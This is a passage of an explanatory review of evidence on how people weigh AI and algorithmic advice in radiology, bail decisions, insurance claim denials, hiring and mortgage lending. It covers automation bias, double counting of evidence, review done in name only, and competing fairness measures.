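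The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, people using it performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Using the AI improved people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than it. In one set of experiments, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People correctly judged 55% of the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They correctly identified 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI, a better result than either achieved alone.

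Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another part of the explanation is that an AI that is better than its user is right in most of their disagreements. Neither account explains why people disagree with the AI in the wrong cases. Showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons made no significant difference on average.

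### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias got its name in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots use automated aids. They distinguished errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. They found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human forecaster they chose instead.

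The same person can follow bad advice and reject good advice. The radiologists who read knee scans with a simulated tool accepted about a third of its wrong answers and overruled a fifth of its right ones. A reader who follows the tool when unsure and overrules it when confident will make both kinds of mistake if their confidence poorly predicts whether they or the tool is right.

The two terms are useful as explanations only if they predict something beyond the mistakes they describe. A doctor who follows wrong advice may have had no way of knowing it was wrong. If automation bias is the cause, people should also look less carefully at other evidence when they have advice.

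*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* tests this prediction with radiologists who read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. With the AI, the pattern reversed, and radiologists who had both did worst in the cases where the history should have helped most. A rational model predicts that radiologists will rely somewhat less on the history when the AI makes the image more informative, but the actual drop was about 2.6 times as large. The radiologists stayed active but engaged less with the history, the information that gave them a chance of improving on the AI.

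In another experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the radiologists gave an AI too little weight, although only 16% thought it was inaccurate and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Algorithm aversion doesn't fit this result very well, because it predicts that people who reject good advice will think poorly of its source.

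### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the clinical history. Each radiologist estimated the probability that the patient had a particular problem, and the researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

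Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not become less accurate by having more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

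To see one way that can happen, suppose 20 of every 100 patients have a lung problem, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. Of the 28 patients with the shadow, 12 have the problem, so a radiologist who sees it should estimate the chance of the problem at 43%, or odds of 3 to 4. The shadow is three times as common in patients with the problem as in the others, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

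Now suppose an AI flags the patient, as it does every patient with the same shadow. The flag adds no information, so the right answer is still 43%. But a radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence will multiply the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 4, and conclude that the chance is 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources with a formula that can be written as

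**final odds = (own odds)^*d* × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^*b***

A person who reasons correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The radiologists behaved as if all of it were new. They also gave it far too little weight, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. Applied to the invented patient, whose chance the radiologist puts at 43% before seeing the AI's output, those weights give:

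| What the AI does | Correct estimate | If the AI's evidence is all treated as new, at full weight | With the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the same shadow | 43% | 69% | 51% |
| Finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 | 87% | 87% | 58% |
| Takes account of everything the radiologist saw, and reports 30% | 30% | 56% | 47% |

The same habits can make a radiologist react too much in one case and too little in another. In the first row, underweighting the AI partly offsets counting the shadow twice. In the second, the radiologist makes little use of a real discovery.

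The third row is the best evidence for double counting, because underweighting alone can't move an estimate in the wrong direction. The AI's 30% is higher than the 20% base rate, so taken alone it suggests a problem, and the radiologist's estimate rises from 43% to 47%. But the AI's prediction was based on the same image and was lower than the radiologist's estimate, so the estimate should have fallen. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' estimates on average, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

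The benchmark was expert opinion rather than a confirmed diagnosis, although the main results held under several other definitions. The researchers also leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave the AI too little weight, in a separate experiment where the AI gave recommendations in words rather than probabilities. Its participants seem to have given the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate, so trust probably still matters.

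### Who gets the blame

A judge may follow a recommendation without finding it persuasive. In Albright's model of the Kentucky bail reform, judges care about visible mistakes, such as releasing someone who then commits a crime. A recommendation to release protects them from some of the blame, because they can point out that the legislature advised release.

After Kentucky added recommendations to the risk bands its judges could already see, the judges became more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Recommendations that only conveyed information should have had no effect, so the change suggests that they also shift blame away from judges.

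Albright estimates, however, that judges had considered the risk band in only about 80% of cases before the new law required it. So Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges could easily have guessed their band, yet the share who got lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

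The recommendation therefore seems to have influenced judges beyond the information it gave them, but blame may not have been the reason. Judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the right to set policy, or because following the recommendation was slightly easier than departing from it, which required a reason, if only a couple of words such as "flight risk". The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright mentions New York judges who routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a low bail that didn't match the risk assessment.

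Judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied followed more recommendations to detain just before they faced voters. Fear of blame explains this better than respect for the tool or the effort of overriding it, because those presumably didn't change as an election approached, while the consequences of a visible mistake became more serious.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability could explain their results. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, which they wouldn't have done if this fear made them unwilling to rule anything out. That counts against one simple version of the theory, but the patients were historical cases and nobody could sue, so the experiment can't show how liability affects radiologists at work.

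### Review in name only

All these explanations assume that the person considers the case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected claims in bulk without opening the patients' files. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, called PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on each bill was one for which the company considered the test or procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for a signature on the denial.

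Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

At that speed, the software is effectively deciding alone, so it hardly matters whether a doctor trusts it or knows how to weigh evidence.

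One of the claims Cigna rejected was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient's doctor had ordered it because of persistent bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency. Cigna turned down a first appeal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the medical record found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process meant to speed up payments to doctors. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna also says that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that a doctor can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code. According to the company, matching codes does not involve algorithms or AI.

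Both accounts could be true. If PxDx rejects 6% of claims, 300,000 denials would mean that it checked about 5 million. But we can't infer from the 94% that Cigna pays automatically whether doctors examined the rest. It also doesn't matter whether code matching counts as an algorithm, since a doctor can sign off on any software's output without checking it.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let them amend the complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025) that three plaintiffs also lost standing because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims.

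But Judge Drozd let the plaintiffs proceed with allegations that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. The plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling only on whether the complaint was legally adequate, so he didn't decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

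On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The two sides had proposed in August that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had already scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is pending in Connecticut.

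Human review can also become a formality when staff have time but little freedom to disagree. UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, which is about five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

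### Overrides without feedback

An appeal is one of the few ways an insurer's doctor could find out that a denial was wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. If 100 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, the doctors would hear about five. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. (People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 90% of all the denials were wrong.)

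Judges and loan officers can see how a decision turned out only if they released the defendant or approved the loan, a problem called selective labels. This means they can see when they were too lenient but not when they were too strict. If they learn only from the mistakes they can see, they will tend to become stricter.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that participants typically had not been able to learn. A participant usually judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without being told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with feedback on outcomes.

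The table shows how people with AI compared with whichever was better alone, in standard deviations:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Experiments where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

This may be part of the reason explanations made no difference on average in the original meta-analysis. They could mislead people who never learn whether the AI was right, but help people who can check which kinds of explanation go with correct answers.

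The evidence is tentative. Both estimates with feedback were compatible with no effect, and none of the studies randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also reanalysed the same studies without adding new ones. Participants who hear the right answer after every case get far better feedback than a judge, who might hear about only some of the people released, months later.

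Berger and colleagues also report that Hullman and colleagues object to this whole line of research because, in some experiments, even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out which answer was correct. People who follow bad advice in such an experiment haven't shown a bias, because they had no information that would have given them a reason to reject it.

### Telling the explanations apart

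*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used hospital records to study radiologists who looked for blood clots in the lungs with the help of AI. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

The radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. They were also much busier, since the number of scans each one read per month nearly doubled. Some may have worried about having to defend dismissing a flagged clot. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but only a large number of missed clots would noticeably change it.

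When radiologists overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot it had not found, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes, but treatment can also clear a clot within weeks. Radiologists also varied widely in how often they overrode the AI. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

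Experiments have been better at telling these explanations apart. The X-ray study can distinguish double counting from underweighting because only double counting would sometimes move people's judgments in the wrong direction. In Kentucky, judges already knew the risk bands, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of information, but not whether judges were deferring to the recommendation or trying to avoid blame. A log of how long each review took can be enough to identify reviews done in name only.

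Separating distrust from double counting requires more data. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proposes a model that includes both, but using it requires the person's answer without the AI, the AI's answer, the person's answer with the AI, and the correct answer. Courts and lenders rarely know the correct answer for every defendant or applicant, and few institutions record what their staff thought before seeing the advice.

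The hospital could at least test whether its radiologists are still checking the AI's readings. It could mix in old scans that the AI is known to have misread, and see whether radiologists catch as many of those errors in the second year as in the first.

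## Does human review make unfair advice fairer?

People can accept every figure about a risk tool and still disagree about whether it is unfair, whereas radiologists can usually agree that software has misread a scan. Such a disagreement arose over COMPAS in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), COMPAS made about as many errors overall for Black defendants as for white ones, but among people who were not rearrested, it was much more likely to have rated the Black defendants high risk. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports that the rate was about twice as high for Black defendants.

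Defenders of COMPAS could point out instead that it is calibrated between groups, as Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unequal Uncertainty*. A given score goes with about the same risk of rearrest for Black and white defendants, so a judge who reads a score of 8 has no reason to adjust it for the defendant's race.

### Why both sides could be right

Four quantities are enough to show how both findings can hold at once:

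- ***p*** is the base rate, the share of a group who will be rearrested.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the share of those people whom the tool flags.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who will not be rearrested whom the tool flags anyway.

The tool correctly flags a share *p* · TPR of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who will not be rearrested, gives

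**FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · TPR**

Suppose that the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in another, and that PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in each. For 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not be rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

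A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, but people who will stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in the other group.

The tool's designers could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. If flags must stay right 60% of the time, the tool can lower Group A's rate to 17% only by identifying 26% of the people in that group who will be rearrested, instead of 60%. If it must still identify 60% of them, its flags in Group A must be right 78% of the time. A flagged person in Group B would then be less likely to be rearrested than a flagged person in Group A, and could fairly complain about getting the same label. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that no tool can satisfy every such standard at once, except in unusual cases such as when the groups have equal base rates.

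The standard of fairness a study uses can affect whether it finds a tool fair. The 2021 review of pretrial tools by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues found that they predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of its 11 studies found that they predicted less well for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the review relied on predictive parity, which requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. A review of false positive rates might have reached a different conclusion.

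None of this proves that COMPAS was fair, because the base rates are rates of rearrest, which depend partly on policing. Leaving a characteristic out of the model doesn't guarantee fairness either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that tools that ignore gender can overestimate the risk that women will reoffend.

The formula also applies to the judge's final decisions if "flag" means "detain", so a judge can't satisfy every standard by being fair-minded, but can make fewer mistakes. If private information raised PPV from 0.6 to 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 15% and 6%. Group A's rate would still be more than twice Group B's, but the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 9.

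### When overrides differ by group

Overrides can also create a disparity that the advice did not have. For example, a tool might recommend releasing 700 defendants and detaining 300 in each of two groups of 1,000 with the same mix of risks.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, but judge detains | 70 | 140 |
| Detention recommended, but judge releases | 150 | 80 |
| Total overrides | 220 | 220 |
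| Released in the end | 780 | 640 |

The judge's overrides mostly help Group 1 and hurt Group 2, so identical advice leads to a 14-percentage-point gap in release rates. A court that monitored only the override rate would miss this, because the judge overrides 22% of the recommendations in each group.

The same mechanism could also correct a biased tool. Doctors could override an algorithm that predicted health costs instead of illness, but they removed little, if any, of its bias.

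The judges who review algorithmic advice may themselves treat defendants unfairly. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail in New York City, where judges released white defendants more often than Black ones. Using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, they estimated that two thirds of this gap would remain between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk. A tool that helped those judges treat defendants more consistently might therefore reduce unfairness, even if the tool had flaws.

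Kentucky's judges seem to have used their discretion unevenly after the state introduced recommendations in 2011. Albright's 2019 study found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, as The Intercept (2020) reported. In later slides on the reform, Albright also reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

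This doesn't settle whether the recommendations made bail less fair. Suppose judges gave lenient bail to 35% of white and 30% of Black defendants before the reform. If those figures rose to 55% and 45%, both groups would be better off, but the gap would have doubled. If they rose to 55% and 50%, the gap would not have changed. In both cases, judges would be rejecting more of the lenient recommendations for Black defendants than for white defendants. Green and Chen cite an analysis of the same reform that found no effect on racial disparities. Judges may also have had private information that differed between defendants with the same score.

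In Virginia, too, judges were more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that the 10% of judges who were more accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it were also fairer.

### An early laboratory test

Green and Chen's experiment, from June 2018, shows two ways people can turn the same advice into different predictions. They recruited 554 members of the public online and gave each one short profiles of 25 defendants, which included race. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested if released, and earned more money for better predictions. A randomly chosen group of 304 also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race.

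When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, they moved their estimates about 60% of the way towards it for Black and white defendants alike. When the score was higher, they moved them 68% of the way for Black defendants and 54% for white ones. The higher scores were usually not much above people's own estimates, so seeing one raised the estimated risk by only 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones.

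Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and a lower risk in 29% and 37%, respectively. However, race had no significant relationship with these adjustments once Green and Chen accounted for other characteristics, such as the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. Participants were adding risk for earlier arrests and convictions that the model had already counted. Black defendants had longer records on average, so this double counting hurt them more, even if participants paid no attention to race.

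Overall, the score still helped both Black and white defendants. For each group, it closed about 39% of the gap between unaided people's false positive rate and the model's. But people who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Some difference is expected if the groups' base rates differed. Participants' opinions of the model's fairness were unrelated to the racial gap in its false positive rates among the defendants they had seen.

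The participants were members of the public who read a paragraph about each case, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about judges. The double counting is more likely to carry over to real courts.

### Overseers with preferences of their own

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger European experiment in which professionals took part. The researchers first recruited 528 people to play applicants. They added numbers against the clock, which stood in for doing a job, and decided how much of a sum to return to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well.

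In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third decided alone, a third saw advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

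| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear bias | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The warning didn't make participants more careful. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and the generic model's advice turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Participants followed the advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Advice that people mostly ignore can still affect enough close decisions to change which group is chosen more often.

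Participants had also said beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred. Those preferences influenced their choices just as much with the fair model as with the generic one or with no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. It is a little encouraging that the fair model did not make those preferences more influential in this experiment, because researchers had worried that biased people would use neutral advice as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

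Some of the participants who followed the discriminatory advice may have done so deliberately. Using gender and nationality raised the generic models' accuracy to about 91–92%, compared with 84.5% for the fair models, so participants had a financial reason to accept the discrimination. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate applicants to test the models on. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Review is unlikely to remove discrimination if the employer rewards reviewers for keeping it.

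### Mortgage lenders and race-blind software

American mortgage lending provides evidence from real decisions on a much larger scale. Most applications pass through software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, the government-backed institutions that buy or insure most home loans. The software can't use race or neighbourhood. It recommends whether to approve the loan, and an underwriter at the lender decides.

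Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared the two using confidential data on applications. Their 2024 working paper covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. The gap shrinks as the comparison takes more into account:

| Comparison between Black and white applicants | Gap in refusals |
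|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points |
| Applicants with the same software recommendation | 4.3 points |
| Also with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, at the same lender | 2 points |

If lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the gap would also have been about 9 points. In the table, two effects of human review appear to cancel out. Lenders often departed from the recommendations, which weakened the effect of the software's disparity. If they had also treated Black and white applicants with the same recommendation alike, the gap would have been about 4.7 points. But they refused the Black applicants more often, which brought the gap back to about 9.

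Most of this second effect reflects stricter standards for things like credit scores and debt, which lenders may apply to everyone. The remaining 2 points could be discrimination in the usual sense, where a lender treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race. Lenders were more likely to override favourable recommendations for Black applicants and unfavourable ones for white applicants.

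Bhutta and colleagues argue that even 2 points is too high an estimate of discrimination, because lenders see things that the data leave out, such as savings. They have two main pieces of evidence. First, the race-blind software was itself 1.5 points less likely to approve Black applicants than white applicants who looked the same in the data, so the data must have left out some differences in risk. Second, among the 100 largest lenders, those that refused white applicants most readily had the largest unexplained gaps for Black applicants, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. This is consistent with strict lenders applying demanding standards to everyone and Black applicants falling short of them more often.

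The argument works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Lenders refused Hispanic applicants about 1 percentage point more often than similar white applicants, and Asian applicants about 1.4 points more often, but the software's assessments showed almost no unrecorded difference in risk. Lenders often attributed these extra refusals to incomplete applications or to information they could not verify. Those are legitimate reasons, but applicants who get less help with the paperwork are more likely to have incomplete files. The researchers found that minority borrowers received poorer service, at least among people who got a loan.

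Other estimates are higher. In a study cited by the working paper, Giacoletti and colleagues used changes in lenders' behaviour within each month to attribute at least half of a 7-point gap between Black and white applicants to unequal treatment. They didn't account for credit scores, but their argument relies on the timing of loans as well as the size of the gap. A study of the early 1990s that did have detailed credit information found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues see the fall since then as a sign that fair-lending enforcement has worked.

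Human judgement may not be the main source of the unexplained gap. The gap was, if anything, larger at online lenders that automate more of the process. A lender that applied the same rules to every applicant would still refuse many more Black applicants, because their credit scores were about 40 points lower on average. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the stricter rules are necessary. Bhutta and colleagues doubt that they always are, since the government carries most of the risk of default.

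### Little effect overall

A 2024 review of 21 articles, conducted by Lawson and colleagues and cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found little evidence that introducing risk scores widened racial gaps in courts, though few of the articles were of high quality. The Dane County trial, which was much better designed, found no significant change in racial fairness either. If tools and overrides often interacted as badly as they did in some of the studies above, racial gaps should have widened in many courts.

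These results count against the strongest warnings about risk tools, but we would also expect them if the tools hardly influenced decisions. The advice changed so few decisions in Dane County that the effect on the overall gap would have been modest even if every change had gone against one group. A tool that judges mostly ignore also can't do much to reduce existing disparities.

### Warning people about bias

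One proposed remedy is to tell people about the software's bias when they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* by asking 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates based on the COMPAS data. The candidates' race and sex were unrelated to their criminal records or to whether they reoffended. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts.

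For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy in judging Black candidates and accuracy in judging white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points without advice to 16.7 with it and 11.1 with the charts. Most of their other measures of unfairness also fell significantly between the first condition and the last.

But participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and the gap expected from chance alone shrinks as the number of cases grows. A single mistake moves the gap by 25 points when there are four candidates of each race, but by about 6 when there are 16. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. An unbiased person with that accuracy would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, close to or above the reported figures.

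Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers of cases made no significant difference. The calculation above suggests otherwise, at least for this measure. The charts may have helped, but showing that would require a new experiment with the same number of cases in each condition.

### Who gets sent to a human

Another common idea is to let software handle the cases where its predictions are fairly certain and leave the rest to people. Sargeant and colleagues examine how this could disadvantage some groups. In the version they call selective abstention, the software withholds its prediction when the uncertainty passes a threshold, and the person decides without it. For a yes-or-no outcome, uncertainty is greatest when the predicted probability is 50%, so a lender might withhold every prediction between 30% and 70%.

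A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person can affect groups differently even if it takes no account of race or sex. Models tend to be less certain about people who are poorly represented in their data, such as applicants with thin credit files. Suppose the rule sends 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group to a loan officer, and 30% in another. Suppose also that officers wrongly refuse 20% of the creditworthy applicants they see, compared with 10% when the software gives a prediction. The overall rates of wrongful refusal are then 11% for the first group and 13% for the second. The second group also waits longer, and its results depend more on which officer picks up the file.

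The result reverses if officers are better at these cases, which is plausible for thin files. If they wrongly refuse only 5%, the two groups' overall rates are 9.5% and 8.5%, and the second group gains from being sent to them more often. Whether deferral is fair to a group therefore depends on how well the officers do, but the extra delay remains either way.

Sargeant and colleagues are pessimistic about the officers, but part of their evidence is a study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, which they wrongly describe as a study of lenders. They make a legal and conceptual argument and present no new data on how often deferral harms anyone.

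They prefer selective friction, an alternative in which the person always sees the prediction, with a yellow warning flag when it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process, which may matter under laws against indirect discrimination. But when the software recommends approving a loan and flags the prediction as uncertain, an officer who is inclined to refuse can use the warning as a reason to do so. If flags appear more often for one group, officers will have this excuse more often with applicants from that group.

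Some of the uncertainty may also come from a fault in the model. It may assign applicants in one group probabilities near 50% because nobody checked its calibration for that group, even though the data would support more confident predictions. Fixing the model would then send fewer of those applicants to an officer, or attach fewer warnings to their files.

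## Which ways of arranging review work better?

Besides sending uncertain cases to a person, an institution can change when the reviewer sees the advice, what appears beside it, who is responsible for the result and what happens after an override. Most of these changes take some of the reviewer's time.

A better arrangement helps the reviewer correct more of the tool's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. The break-even condition implies that rejecting right advice does more damage as the tool improves. Many trials report little besides overall accuracy, which combines the two effects. Most of these trials also use written cases or images, so their results are weaker evidence about clinics, courts and banks.

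### Judging before seeing the advice

There is little evidence that it helps to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's, although this is often recommended to keep the software's answer from anchoring them.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for the task. It analysed each case, then compared its reasoning with the doctor's and critiqued both. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval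 1.1 to 16). They also took about a minute less per case, although this wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers planted no errors in the advice, and the AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore shows more about accepting correct advice than about catching wrong advice.

The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software answer before it receives the doctor's view.

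Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging first helps people catch errors. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI was 96% accurate. Its accuracy was actually 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

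In the last ten, all of the advice was wrong, so a participant's accuracy equalled the share of wrong advice they corrected. Participants who judged first corrected 52%, and those who saw the AI first corrected 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, though these stayed about as accurate throughout. The researchers tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy made participants trust the AI too much and question their own judgement instead. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

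Judging first might still help the hospital, even if it doesn't help the physician. Suppose unaided physicians are right about 75% of these recordings, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If a fault cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, physicians would disagree with it in 45% of cases instead of 30%. One physician hearing ten recordings would hardly notice the change. A hospital that logged 240 first answers before the fault and 240 after it would see disagreements rise from about 72 to about 108, without having to know who was right.

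*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on skin conditions, provides the best-known support for having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Its lead author told Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that seeing the AI's recommendation first made people, including doctors, defer to it more. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, but the share of participants who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong differed. Among doctors who saw explanations written by a language model, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's recommendation came first.

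That is a weak measure of deference. The experiment divided 153 doctors among eight groups, so 19 points amounts to three or four doctors. Each doctor also saw only two or three cases with wrong advice, and unaided doctors named the right condition first 11.5% of the time. A doctor who ignored the AI completely would therefore have had about a three in four chance of missing all of those cases and being counted as deferential.

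### Warnings and confidence signals

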